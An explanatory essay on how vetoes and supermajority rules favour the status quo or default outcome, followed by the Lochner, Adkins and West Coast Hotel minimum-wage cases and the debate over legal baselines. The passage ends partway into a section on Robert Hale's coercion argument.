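# Vetoes and the status quo: who benefits when change can be blocked and inaction cannot

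## How vetoes protect whatever is already in place

A veto is the power to stop a decision by withholding consent. Vetoes exist wherever a procedure needs several people or bodies to agree. A president can refuse to sign a bill, an upper house can reject what the lower house passes, a court can strike down a statute, and more than a third of the voters can block a motion in a club whose rules require a two-thirds vote. Constitution writers usually add vetoes to protect against hasty or oppressive laws. But because a veto can block a proposed change and can't remedy harm that comes from leaving things alone, a system with many vetoes tends to favour whoever was already doing well when the vetoes were introduced.

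### Veto players and default outcomes

Much of the vocabulary comes from George Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). A *veto player* is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the status quo, and the *status quo* is the set of laws, rights and holdings in force when someone makes a proposal. Greece has one institutional veto player, its parliament. The United States has three (the House, the Senate and the President), though a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the President. A *veto point* is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal. One bill may face several, such as a committee vote, a floor vote and the president's decision whether to sign.

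Tsebelis measures how open a system is to change by the winset of the status quo, the set of alternatives that all the veto players would accept in place of what exists. If the winset is empty, nothing can pass. An extra veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and has no effect on it when the new player's views lie between those of the existing players. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority therefore adds no real obstacle to change, while one from the opposite camp adds a large one. In the European Union, member governments each had a veto until the late 1980s because they decided by unanimity. The Single European Act then let them decide by qualified majority in the Council of Ministers, and within five years they had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market.

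A veto holder can block a change but cannot use the veto to enact one. When President Mitterrand, a socialist, faced a right-wing majority in the French parliament, he refused to sign the government's ordinances. This left French law as it was, but only until the majority passed the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. To enact a law of his own, he would have needed the power to propose it and the consent of a parliament that opposed him. A veto holder can sometimes win a change through bargaining, by refusing something that others badly want until they grant something else. A legislature can also use a project that both sides want as leverage against the veto. *Veto Institutions, Hostage‐Taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2024) analyses such tactics in a model where two parties alternate in control of the legislature and the executive. But threats of this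 kind work on people who need a change, and anyone content with existing law loses nothing in a deadlock.

A successful veto leads to the *default outcome*, which is whatever happens if no decision is made. This is usually the status quo, but the two can differ, although most writing on vetoes treats them as the same. If the United States Congress fails to agree on a budget, for example, agencies lose their authority to spend instead of continuing with last year's spending. Goodin and List (2003) point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that the designers of a voting rule could name any option as the default, even one that nobody votes for.

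Another term that causes trouble in practice is *baseline*, the state of affairs against which people judge something to be a change, a gain or a loss. When a temporary tax cut expires, two people can both have the facts right and still describe the result differently. The one who takes this year's rates as the baseline sees a tax rise, while the one who takes the statute as written sees the law working as planned.

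### Nine legislators and seven votes

Suppose nine legislators must set the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 1 to 9. The first wants it at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. Changing the law takes seven votes.

Suppose the law stands at 3. A proposal to raise it to 4 gets six votes, from legislators 4 to 9, but needs seven. The seventh would have to come from legislator 3, who already has exactly the law she wants and would reject even an increase to 3.1. A proposal to lower the law to 2 gets only two votes. The law therefore stays at 3, and a law at 7 would stay in place for the same reasons, with the directions reversed.

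| Law now | Votes to raise it by 1 | Votes to lower it by 1 | If change needs 7 votes | If change needs 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | moves | moves |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | stuck | moves |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | stuck | stuck |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | stuck | moves |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | moves | moves |

The policies from 3 to 7 form the *gridlock interval*, the range of existing policies that nobody can change under a given voting rule and set of preferences. For *n* legislators in a line and a quota of *q* votes (more than half), the interval runs from the ideal policy of legislator *n* − *q* + 1 to that of legislator *q*. With nine legislators and a quota of seven, it runs from 9 − 7 + 1 = 3 to 7. Under simple majority, *q* is 5 and both ends fall on legislator 5, so the only stable law is at 5. Under unanimity, the interval runs from 1 to 9 and includes every legislator's ideal policy.

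Suppose two such chambers differ only in where the law stood when they adopted the seven-vote rule, at 3 in the first and at 7 in the second. A simple majority rule would have moved the law to 5 in both. Under the seven-vote rule, the law in the first chamber stays at 3. Legislators 1, 2 and 3 prefer this to 5, legislator 4 is indifferent, and the other five prefer 5. The law in the second chamber stays at 7, which benefits legislators 7, 8 and 9. The text of the rule mentions neither side, and the advantage comes entirely from where the law stood on the day of adoption. Reformers can gain this advantage as easily as anyone. If they had moved the law from 3 to 7 the week before the first chamber adopted the rule, the rule would now protect their reform.

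Tsebelis notes that whether an observer likes policy stability depends on whether she likes the status quo. He is surprised how often people ignore this tautology. He adds that economists tend to value stability because private parties can plan around rules that will not change, while political scientists tend to worry about governments that cannot adapt.

A law that vetoes protect can become open to change if legislators' views shift far enough. If every legislator's ideal point rises by one, the gridlock interval becomes 4 to 8. A law at 3 then falls outside it, and seven legislators will accept any replacement above 3 and below 5. A law at 5 would survive any shift of up to two points.

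Changing the default matters more. Suppose the law is still at 7 but has an expiry date (a sunset clause), and having no safety rule counts as 1. Renewal at 7 now gets only five votes and fails. Legislator 3 holds the deciding vote and prefers no rule to anything stricter than 5, so the strictest rule that seven legislators will support is just under 5. The side that wants stricter rules has lost its protection, even though the legislators and the quota are the same. A veto therefore protects the default outcome, and it protects the status quo only when the two are the same.

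Quotas are also often higher than they look. Some rules require a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so every absence counts as a "no". Tsebelis calculates that such a rule requires three quarters of those present when a third of the members are away, and all of them when half are away. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, describes a 100-member body where 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 do not vote. The measure would pass by a simple majority or even a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but it fails if it needs a majority of the membership. Vermeule defends such rules in some circumstances, partly because they stop a well-organised minority from winning votes when the majority is absent. A party that votes against everything has a similar effect. If four of six equal parties must agree and one always refuses, four of the other five must agree. The best-known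 hidden quota is the filibuster in the United States Senate, which lets 41 of 100 senators block most bills.

### Three meanings of inaction

When a veto succeeds, people say that "nothing happens." This can mean that the law's text stays the same, that its effects stay the same, or that the state does nothing, and any one of these can be true while the others are false.

A law's effects can change while its text stays the same, which political scientists call policy drift. Over thirty years, inflation can remove most of the value of a fee that a statute fixes in dollars. A privacy law written for paper files has different consequences once cheap computers can search millions of records. The state also has to act to enforce laws that no legislator has changed. A landlord who evicts a tenant under an old statute, for example, needs a judge to issue an order and officers to carry it out. And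 when a statute reaches its expiry date, the law changes even though the legislature does nothing.

The political scientist Anthony McGann traces the steps from a legal text to what people get from it. Officials and judges interpret the text to produce a policy, the policy combines with the technology and customs of the day to produce an outcome, and people value that outcome according to their preferences. A supermajority rule makes the text hard to change, but interpretation, technology, customs and preferences can still change. It even gives courts and agencies more freedom to interpret the text, because a legislature that struggles to pass anything also struggles to correct readings it dislikes. Tsebelis likewise expects that judges and bureaucrats may legislate themselves where lawmakers cannot act.

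If the nine legislators' rule keeps its wording while its actual strictness falls from 6 to 4, the strictness stays inside the gridlock interval throughout. Five legislators would vote to raise it back to 5, but they need seven votes. Anyone who says the seven-vote requirement "preserves the status quo" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the rule's wording or its strictness.

### Unanimity as protection, and the replies

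James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic defence of vetoes in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Any collective decision can harm the people who voted against it, through a tax, a prohibition, or a road across somebody's field. The more votes a decision needs, the less often this can happen, and under unanimity it cannot happen, because anyone who expected to lose would refuse. Unanimity also guarantees efficiency in one narrow sense, since a measure that everyone freely accepts should leave nobody worse off. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and these rise steeply as the last few holdouts realise how much they can demand for their consent. The best rule for a given kind of decision minimises the total of this effort and the harm to the losers. When a decision could do the losers serious damage, that rule may require well over half the votes.

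Later defenders have narrowed the argument to particular kinds of law. Law & Liberty's *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules* builds on the book to argue that legislatures pass too many spending laws under simple majority, because interest groups press hard for them and few organised groups oppose them, and that a higher voting threshold would correct for this. The article is much more tentative about applying a higher threshold to regulation. This defence is easier to check than the general one because it depends on which groups lobby and what they lobby for. It does not support a supermajority rule where organised interests want the law left unchanged.

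The weakness of the general defence is that it counts the costs a new decision would impose but not those the existing allocation of rights and property already imposes. Buchanan and Tullock take that allocation as given, and say openly that they "jump over" the question of how it came about. If a factory fouls the river above a town, for example, unanimity lets the factory's owner refuse any law against the discharge, and the townspeople bear a cost they never agreed to. Amartya Sen gives a harsher example: if stopping the fire would have made Nero feel worse off, then letting Rome burn was efficient in the sense that unanimity secures.

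Defenders of a supermajority rule say that a reform lacks the support it needs. Brian Barry replied in 1965 that the status quo could not get that much support either. Douglas Rae took this objection further in the 1970s. If people applied the principle of consent to every outcome, including carrying on as before, they might find, in a line that Goodin and List quote, that they had "refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same". Since they must do one or the other, universal consent is impossible once people disagree. A unanimity rule only determines who must live under an arrangement they rejected.

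Rae also looked at how likely a person is to end up on the losing side under different voting rules. If missing a law she needs hurts her as much as getting a law she opposes, simple majority puts her on the losing side least often. Unanimity is better for her only if unwanted laws hurt much more than missing ones. Whether they do seems to be the main question, and it has no general answer because it depends on the kind of law and on how tolerable the starting point is.

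McGann examines the claim that vetoes protect minorities by imagining someone who must choose a voting rule without knowing her future interests or what the law will be. She judges each rule by the worst result she could be stuck with and could not help to overturn. For legislator 1 in the nine-member chamber, that result is a law at 5 under simple majority, at 7 under the seven-vote rule, and at 9 under unanimity. For legislator 5, the worst results under the same three rules are a law at 5, at 3 or 7, and at 1 or 9. Every member's worst case gets worse as the quota rises, and McGann proves that this is true in general.

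He also shows that a higher quota can strip a small minority of all its influence. Suppose eight voters sit at the corners of a triangle, three at *a*, three at *b* and two at *c*. If five votes are enough to win, any two corners can win together, so the pair at *c* are as useful to a coalition as the voters at either other corner. If the quota rises to six, the voters at *a* and *b* can decide every vote without the pair at *c*, who can no longer help either group win without the other.

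McGann's proof does not fully refute Buchanan and Tullock, however. It assumes a person who does not know what the law will be, but someone who knows and likes the law has good reason to want a high quota, which is the original complaint about vetoes. The proof also measures protection by the ability to undo a bad result, and although a majority can return property it regrets confiscating, it cannot bring back people it has had killed. The case for a veto therefore survives the replies where the starting point is bearable and the damage would be permanent. It is much weaker where people are complaining about the starting point itself.

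### Supermajority rules that do not favour the status quo

A high quota need not favour the existing law. In the familiar kind of supermajority rule, which Goodin and List call asymmetrical, one option is the default and wins unless a rival reaches the quota. The default may win with hardly any votes. Under a *symmetrical* supermajority rule, every option, including the existing law, must reach the same quota, and if none does, the result is a tie and nothing is decided. For example, six legislators might favour option A and three option B, with a quota of seven. B wins under an asymmetrical rule that makes it the default, while a symmetrical rule produces a tie and simple majority rule selects A.

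Goodin and List prove that a voting rule can have only two of three attractive features: letting a minority block, treating the options alike, and avoiding ties between options with unequal support. In the six-to-three vote, if the three can block A and the rule allows no tie, then B wins with three votes. If the rule also treats the options alike, A must win in the reverse case, where A has three votes and B has six. B would then win with three votes and lose with six, which is absurd. Simple majority doesn't let a minority block, the asymmetrical rule doesn't treat the options alike, and the symmetrical rule allows ties when support is unequal.

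Ties are a serious drawback. Goodin and List suggest ways to resolve them, such as letting courts extrapolate from earlier decisions or, in a federation, letting each member state decide for itself. The second remedy suits a body like the European Union, where the status quo differs from state to state and a single default would be arbitrary. It helps less in the case of the town below the factory, because the discharge must either continue or stop during the tie, and whoever decides which has in effect chosen a default.

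The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. The usual supermajority rules do not treat both options alike. Their defenders accept the theorem but deny that it settles much about whether favouring one option is wrong. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that a privilege for one option only needs a justification, and that many are available. Adam Przeworski lists some, including the prudential argument that some errors are worse than others, which is why criminal courts favour acquittal, and that people who dislike risk may prefer a situation they know to one they do not.

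Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules*, turns that prudence into an exact condition on when the result should flip if every voter's preference flips. Under simple majority it always does (ties aside). Hermida-Rivera requires it to flip exactly when at least *q* voters are on one side. He reasons that a lopsided vote suggests the legislators are sure and a close one suggests they are not, and that an unsure legislature should probably avoid a risky and costly reform. He proves that, for any quota above half, the qualified majority rules with that quota are the only ones that meet this condition while treating voters alike and never penalising an option for gaining support. In the nine-member chamber, a vote of seven to two for reform changes the law and the reverse vote keeps it, but a vote of six to three keeps the law whichever side has the majority.

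The theorem is sound, but this reading of it is open to doubt. A six-to-three split may mean that nobody is sure, or that all nine people are certain and want different things, as the nine legislators do. The advice to keep the status quo when in doubt also rests on the assumption that the status quo is safer. That assumption is reasonable for a bridge design that has stood for fifty years, but much less so for a river that gets dirtier every month.

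### Vetoes and the quality of proposals

Everything so far takes the proposals as given. In practice somebody has to write them, and a bill that must satisfy its opponents may be a better bill. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, build a model of this. (The *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted the paper, according to the home page of its first author, Hirsch, in *Alexander V. Hirsch*.)

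In the model, a policy has a position *y* on a left–right line and a quality *q*, which covers things all sides value, such as lower cost or competent administration. A person whose ideal position is *x* gets *q* − (*x* − *y*)² from the policy. Two developers, one on each side, can write policies of higher quality at a cost of α per unit of quality. A centrist whose ideal position is 0 then picks a policy, and two veto players, one on each side, can reject it and keep the status quo.

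In an example worked from the model's formulas, the developers are at −1 and 1, the veto players are at −0.5 and 0.5, and the cost parameter α is 3. The existing law is at −0.5 and has negligible quality. This is the left veto player's ideal position, and he would lose 0.25 if the law moved to 0, so the right-hand developer must add 0.25 units of quality to win his consent. Doing so is worthwhile for her, but moving the law further right would require more extra quality than the move is worth to her. The left-hand developer stays out because developing a bill good enough to beat hers would take more effort than it is worth to him. The centrist gets his favourite position and 0.25 units of quality. Without the veto players, both developers would compete for his approval, and he could expect about 0.14.

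If the existing law is instead at 0 and everything else stays the same, neither developer finds it worthwhile to try to win the opposing veto player's consent, so nobody writes a proposal and the centrist gets 0. The same vetoes made him better off in one case and worse off in the other because the status quo was different.

Hirsch and Shotts find that pattern more generally, partly by proof and partly by computation. Very moderate veto players dampen the competition between developers, and very extreme ones can stop it altogether. Somewhat extreme ones can help the centrist if the existing law is far from the centre, because then one side wants change badly enough to put work into a high-quality proposal. This is surprising because, in models with a fixed set of policies, vetoes hurt a centrist most in those cases. It also means that a serious proposal with no counter-proposal from the other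 side does not necessarily show that politics has broken down.

The model shows how blocking power could have benefits, but not how often it does. Hirsch and Shotts say they measure only what a centrist with a say over the rules would want, not the welfare of society. They also study a single round, so nobody in the model worries that a new law will become the next status quo. The benefit depends on the two sides agreeing about what counts as quality, and on somebody having the staff and money to produce it. That spending falls to the side that wants change. In the worked case, the right-hand developer spent 0.75 on her proposal, while the developer whom the old law suited better spent nothing.

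## Lochner and minimum-wage law: the courts' neutral starting point

Courts with the power of *judicial review* also hold a veto, because they may refuse to enforce a statute that they find contrary to the constitution. They can use it only after the statute has been enacted and somebody sues. Once a court refuses, the rules that applied before the statute apply again. For employment contracts in the United States, those are mostly rules of *common law*, which judges have built up case by case. These rules determine who owns what, which promises a court will enforce, and what counts as force or fraud. An employer who defeats a minimum-wage law therefore goes back to a contract that judges will enforce and property that the police will protect.

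Between 1905 and 1937 the Supreme Court struck down several laws on working hours and wages. To do so, the Justices had to decide what employers and workers were entitled to before the legislature intervened. In 1937 they changed the answer they had given in 1923.

### Hours in a bakery

Joseph Lochner owned a bakery in Utica, New York, where state law limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. A county court convicted him, for the second time, of letting an employee work longer, and fined him $50. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction by a vote of five to four.

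The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take away anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the majority, read "liberty" to include the right to buy and sell labour. He accepted that a state could limit this right under its *police power*, its general authority to protect safety, health, morals and welfare, but he thought the hours limit fell outside that power. He rejected it as a labour law because bakers were as able as other men to look after themselves, and the public had no stake in how long they worked. He also rejected the health justification, since almost every job affects health a little, and a legislature that could limit bakers' hours on that ground could do the same for bank clerks who work under artificial light. He did not object to the statute's other rules for bakeries, which covered drainage, washrooms, ceiling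 heights and domestic animals.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting with two colleagues, quoted medical writers on flour dust, heat and night work to show that reasonable people could believe long hours harmed bakers. He did not claim that these writers settled the matter, but he argued that a court in doubt should let the statute stand. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented separately and also called for deference to the legislature.

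The first New York appeal court upheld the law by three votes to two, and the second by four to three. The US Supreme Court then struck it down by five to four. Over the three appeals, eleven judges voted for the law and ten against it, but the law fell because the majority on the last court opposed it.

Peckham suspected the legislature of motives other than health, with some reason. David Bernstein's *Lochner v. New York* (2005) traces the law to a campaign by unionised bread bakers, who wanted more leisure and feared lung disease. Employers usually paid them by the day, so a baker who earned two dollars for twelve hours hoped to earn the same for ten, a rise of a fifth in his hourly pay. The bakers also expected shorter shifts to spread the available work among more men. A case summary also titled *Lochner v. New York* adds that Henry Weismann, a union leader who fought for the law, later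 became a bakery owner and helped represent Lochner against it.

Many similar laws survived. The Court had upheld an eight-hour limit for miners in 1898, and it later upheld a ten-hour limit for women in 1908 and one for mill and factory workers of both sexes in 1917. The 1917 decision was hard to reconcile with *Lochner*, since a bakery is a kind of factory. The Court treated wage laws differently.

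### Wages in a hospital and a hotel

In 1918 Congress created a board to set minimum wages for women and children in the District of Columbia, high enough to cover living costs and protect their health and morals. A children's hospital that paid some of its women less than the board's rate sued. A 21-year-old elevator operator named Lyons, who had earned $35 a month and two meals a day at a hotel, also sued. The hotel was happy with her work but let her go because it could not lawfully keep her at that wage. She said it was the best job she could get, and she wanted it back on the old terms.

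Opponents of the minimum wage won by five votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), with Justice Louis Brandeis taking no part. Justice George Sutherland wrote that freedom of contract was "the general rule and restraint the exception", and that only exceptional circumstances could justify limiting it. He reviewed the limits the Court had already allowed, such as price controls on businesses of a special public character, rules on how employers paid wages, and maximum hours. None of these regulated the amount of the wage in an ordinary private job, which he called "the heart of the contract".

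Some of Sutherland's objections concerned how this particular board worked. It had fixed $16.50 a week for a woman who served food, $15 for one who worked in a laundry, and $9 for a beginner in a laundry, and he could not see how the same woman could live on such different sums. His other objections applied to any minimum wage. He argued that a power to set minimum wages would also be a power to set maximum ones. Women had gained the vote in 1920, and he thought it inconsistent to treat them as incapable of bargaining. He also expected that in a slump, less capable workers would find no employer willing to pay the legal rate.

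Chief Justice William Howard Taft replied in dissent that the poorest workers take more or less whatever an employer offers, and that legislatures may act on that assumption. He saw no difference in principle between regulating hours and wages, because the two are multiplied together to give a worker's pay. Taft admitted that economists disagreed about whether minimum wages helped the people they were meant for, but he did not think it was the Court's job to settle the question.

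Sutherland denied that the Court had any power to nullify acts of Congress. He said judges only compare a statute with the Constitution and apply whichever is supreme. He was partly right, because a judge must give a legal reason for striking down a law, while a president can veto a bill because he dislikes it. But here the legal reason rested on one broad word, "liberty", and the ruling left the wage board with no more power than if a president had vetoed the bill that created it.

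### From Tipaldo to Parrish

A decade later New York tried to write a minimum-wage law that would survive *Adkins*. Its 1933 statute made a woman's wage unlawful only if it was below both the cost of living and the fair value of her work. The state jailed a laundry manager named Tipaldo to await trial for disobeying a wage order, and New York's highest court set him free. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four in *Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo* (1936).

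Justice Pierce Butler's majority opinion relied heavily on how New York had framed its appeal. The state's lawyers had argued that their law differed from the one in *Adkins*, and had not asked the Court to overrule that case. Butler therefore treated *Adkins* as binding, and read it to deny the states any power to fix women's wages. He also argued that a minimum wage for women alone would make them lose jobs to men. The National Woman's Party had filed a brief against the law, and seven other states had filed briefs supporting it.

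Ten months later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed itself in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), overruling *Adkins* by five votes to four. It ruled for Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid who had sued her employer for the difference between her pay and the Washington state minimum of $14.50 for a 48-hour week. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution protects liberty and does not mention freedom of contract. He reasoned that a regulation satisfies due process if it is reasonable and serves the community, and that the legislature was entitled to conclude that badly paid women had little bargaining power.

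Justice Owen Roberts, who had sided with Butler in 1936, cast the deciding vote. He voted on the Parrish case in December 1936, before President Roosevelt announced his plan to add Justices to the Court, although people at the time linked Roberts's change to that plan. Congress enacted a national minimum wage in 1938, but inflation lowers its value whenever Congress fails to raise it.

The judicial veto had worked unevenly in the meantime. Washington's statute dated from 1913, and Hughes noted that it had stayed in force throughout, although it closely resembled the law the Court struck down in *Adkins*. Oregon's minimum-wage law had survived a Supreme Court challenge in 1917 because the Justices split evenly, and a tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place. The default outcome favoured the reform because Oregon's supreme court had upheld the law, but a tie would also have preserved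 a ruling against it.

### Who subsidises whom?

Both *Adkins* and *West Coast Hotel* contain an argument about who is paying for whom. In *Adkins*, Sutherland described a subsidy, though he never used the word. He wrote that to the extent that a minimum wage exceeded the value of the work, it was "a compulsory exaction from the employer for the support of a partially indigent person". In his view, the employer had not caused the worker's poverty, and anything he paid her relieved it. Sutherland compared him to a grocer, who owes a hungry customer only the food her money buys. If the burden of supporting the worker belonged to anybody, he wrote, it belonged "to society as a whole".

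Hughes described the same situation the opposite way. He reasoned that because someone has to meet the bare cost of living, taxpayers must make up in relief whatever workers lose in wages. He wrote that the community need not provide "what is in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

Suppose a chambermaid needs $14.50 a week to live, her hotel pays her $12, and the city gives her the rest in relief. If the state then sets a minimum wage of $14.50 a week and she keeps her job, the hotel pays $2.50 more and the city $2.50 less. Sutherland and Hughes could agree on all of these figures but would disagree about what the hotel owed her in the first place.

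| What the hotel owes | Without the law | With a $14.50 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed wage, $12 | The city supports the maid with $2.50 | The hotel must support her with $2.50 |
| The cost of her living, $14.50 | The city subsidises the hotel by $2.50 | The hotel pays its own costs |
| The value of her work, say $13 | The city subsidises the hotel by $1 and supports the maid with $1.50 | The hotel pays $1 that it owed and $1.50 in support |

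The last row resembles the position Hughes took a year earlier in his *Morehead* dissent. He granted that an employer who pays the full value of the work should not also have to bear the cost of supporting the worker. But New York had shown that employers paid very different wages for identical work, and that the city's relief bureau was topping up the pay of many employed women. Hughes concluded that some employers were paying less than the work was worth, and that the state could make them pay the difference. Washington's law had no test of value, so in 1937 Hughes assumed that state officials took the value of the work into account.

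Justice Harlan Stone had already gone further in 1936, arguing that making an industry cover its workers' living costs was no more objectionable than making it cover the cost of their accidents, as workers' compensation laws did. He also doubted that the agreed wage was fair, since poverty forced it on workers and ruthless competitors forced it on employers.

The change of baseline explains most of the difference between the two "subsidies", though some of it came from facts about bargaining and relief that the Depression had made hard to ignore. Neither baseline is self-evidently right. Sutherland's grocer raises a real difficulty for Stone, because it is not obvious why the one person who gives a poor woman work should pay for her support while everyone else pays nothing. Stone's comparison with accidents answers part of this, since an employer who uses somebody's labour all week depends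 on her being fed and housed. But the example leaves out what happened to Lyons, whose employer let her go. If the hotel dismisses the chambermaid, the city may have to pay the whole $14.50, whichever side is right about who was subsidising whom.

### Neutrality and inaction

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a general theory on this contrast in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). According to Bernstein's "Lochner's Legacy's Legacy" (2003), Sunstein saw the Court's main error as treating a market run under the common law as part of nature and using it as the baseline for judging what the state did, rather than as judicial activism.

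Sunstein's argument starts from the idea that government should be neutral between private parties. It may legislate for the public, but may not simply take from an employer to benefit a worker. The Justices equated neutrality with inaction, so they thought a state that left the wage bargain alone was taking nobody's side. By inaction they meant leaving people with what the common law gave them, such as an owner's right to keep others off his property until they accept his terms. They therefore required a special justification for a statute that moved wages away from the resulting bargain, which they saw as interference, but not for the bargain itself.

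But judges made the common law and officials enforce it, and it has winners and losers like any statute. The economist Robert Hale used this point in the 1920s to argue that property law is a form of coercion. A court that strikes down departures from the common law is protecting one set of legal rules against another. It may be right to do so, but it cannot call the result neutral on the ground that the state has done nothing. On this reading, Hughes's sentence about subsidies is where the Court gave up the common law as its baseline.

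This describes Sutherland's opinion well, since he made the employer's existing entitlement the general rule and required the legislature to justify any exception. It fits *Lochner* less closely, because Peckham asked mainly whether long hours in a bakery endangered health. Judicial review can also extend to the common law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court held that Alabama's common-law rules on libel had to satisfy the First Amendment, just as a statute would.

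Sunstein thought the old baseline had survived in other areas. One of his examples is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court upheld Congress's limits on contributions to candidates but struck down its limits on election spending, and rejected the aim of equalising the influence of rich and poor. Sunstein objected that the ruling treats the existing distribution of wealth as given. A cap on spending counts as government interference with speech, but the property law that lets one citizen buy a thousand times as much airtime as another does not count as government action.

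The comparison of *Buckley* to *Lochner* has weak points. The First Amendment expressly protects speech, but the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract in employment. Members of Congress who cap campaign spending are also writing the rules for their own re-election, and a challenger may need to spend more than a well-known incumbent, so a judicial veto could protect challengers. The Court in *Buckley* also upheld public funding for presidential campaigns, so Congress could change the distribution of campaign money by adding to it, though not by limiting what people spent.

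Sunstein's theory also leaves open which baseline to choose. Someone can agree that the common law is a human creation and still defend it as the best available starting point, perhaps because people have planned around it. But they have to argue for it on its merits, as Sunstein wanted.

### Bernstein's objections

Bernstein argues that three of Sunstein's historical claims are wrong: that the Justices thought the common law was part of nature, that they were trying to protect a "natural" distribution of wealth from redistribution, and that they abandoned *Lochner* because they came to see inaction as the wrong baseline.

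The opinions give the first objection considerable support. Peckham and Sutherland took the right to contract from the due process clauses and earlier decisions, and neither argued that the common law was natural. The Court also let legislatures rewrite large parts of the common law. In 1917 it upheld workers' compensation laws, which replaced common-law accident rules and made employers pay for injuries. But *Coppage v. Kansas* (1915), which struck down a law protecting union members, is evidence against the objection. Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote for the majority that inequalities of fortune follow "from the nature of things" wherever there is private property and free contract. Sutherland quoted another passage from the same opinion with approval.

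Sutherland conceded that workers had an ethical right to a living wage, and his remark that the burden belonged to society, if to anybody, seems to leave room for tax-funded relief. He objected to making the employer pay. That objection is narrower than a general defence of the existing distribution of wealth, and Bernstein is right to separate the two. Yet Sutherland could call the payment an exaction only because he had already assumed that the bargained wage was roughly what the employer owed. His argument in *Adkins* depended on that baseline whether or not the Justices cared about protecting the rich.

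The third objection is the strongest, because the sentence about subsidies, read alone, gives a misleading picture of why Parrish won. In *West Coast Hotel* the U.S. Supreme Court first upheld the law because legislatures deserve deference, then turned to the cost of relief as "an additional and compelling consideration". Three years earlier it had upheld minimum prices for milk for similar reasons. The historian Barry Cushman, whose *Rethinking the New Deal Court* (1998) Bernstein cites, traces the collapse of the old doctrine to concessions the Court had made in earlier decisions.

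Sunstein conceded in reply that his article was not a work of legal history and called Bernstein's article a valuable addition. But he maintained that the Court's narrow view of the police power was closely tied to its use of common-law baselines. This claim is more modest than his original one, and it fits *Adkins*.

### Other readings of *Lochner*

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account was that reactionary Justices, influenced by Social Darwinism, had read their own economics into the Constitution to benefit big business. Bernstein calls this a morality tale that New Deal supporters told about their opponents. Against it he cites, among other work, a book by Michael Phillips, who found that the Court rarely struck down economic regulations on these grounds. Bernstein (2018) reports that even Paul Kens, a historian who still resists much of the revisionist case, now accepts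 that liberty of contract grew out of long-standing judicial traditions.

Howard Gillman's *The Constitution Besieged* (1993) attributes the decisions to an old hostility to *class legislation*, meaning laws that benefit one group at the expense of others without serving the public. This explanation fits *Lochner* well, because a union had campaigned for the law and Peckham doubted that health was its real purpose. On this reading, the Court's veto resembles the supermajority rules that some writers recommend against spending laws won by lobbyists. It also has the same limit, since a court has nothing to strike down when a lobby wants an old rule left alone.

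Bernstein himself puts more weight on individual rights. He points out that the same reading of the due process clause produced *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), which protected the teaching of foreign languages, and *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), which protected private schools. The Court kept both decisions after it abandoned *Lochner*, and built on *Meyer* in the 1960s and 1970s when it recognised rights to contraception and abortion. Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* gives another example that libertarians use, *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917). Louisville had forbidden white owners to sell homes to black buyers on mostly white blocks, and vice versa, and the Court struck the ordinance down as a violation of liberty of contract. The common-law baseline, under which an owner may sell to anyone, was better for black buyers than the new law, so the Court's veto protected them.

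In *Against Lochner*, Akhil Reed Amar (2018) doubts that liberty of contract was the Justices' real motive in 1905, because they accepted so many other limits on it. He thinks hostility to redistribution explains the pattern better, a view close to Sunstein's. But the decisions span more than thirty years and involve over two dozen Justices, so they may not share a single motive. Peckham's worry about bank clerks and Sutherland's worry about employers who pay for other people's poverty are different arguments and may have different explanations.

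Critics compare *Lochner* to different later decisions depending on what they think it got wrong. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the error was to protect a right that the Constitution does not contain. Dissenting in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which struck down a ban on gay sex, he wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment protected such conduct no more than it protected working over sixty hours a week in a bakery. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the majority used the First Amendment to limit the government's power to make businesses pay for advertising. Justice Stephen Breyer cited *Lochner* and objected that judges were again restricting economic regulation.

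## Robert Hale's argument that property law shapes market outcomes

When Justice Sutherland objected to the minimum wage in 1923, he took the bargained wage as his baseline. A few months later, Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that property law supplies much of people's bargaining power, so a government influences wages even if it never sets one.

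Hale's article reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the state to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts, regulate monopoly prices and do little else to direct the economy. Hale thought people under such a state would face a good deal of coercion from officials and from each other, although officials would seem to coerce them little and other people not at all.

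### From the right to exclude to the wage

Hale argues that when officials protect property, they not only leave the owner alone but also force everyone else to keep off what she owns unless she consents. This goes further than keeping the peace, because it applies even to people who use no violence. The owner can lift the prohibition for anyone she likes, so she can demand something in return, such as five cents for a bag of peanuts or a week of unpleasant work.

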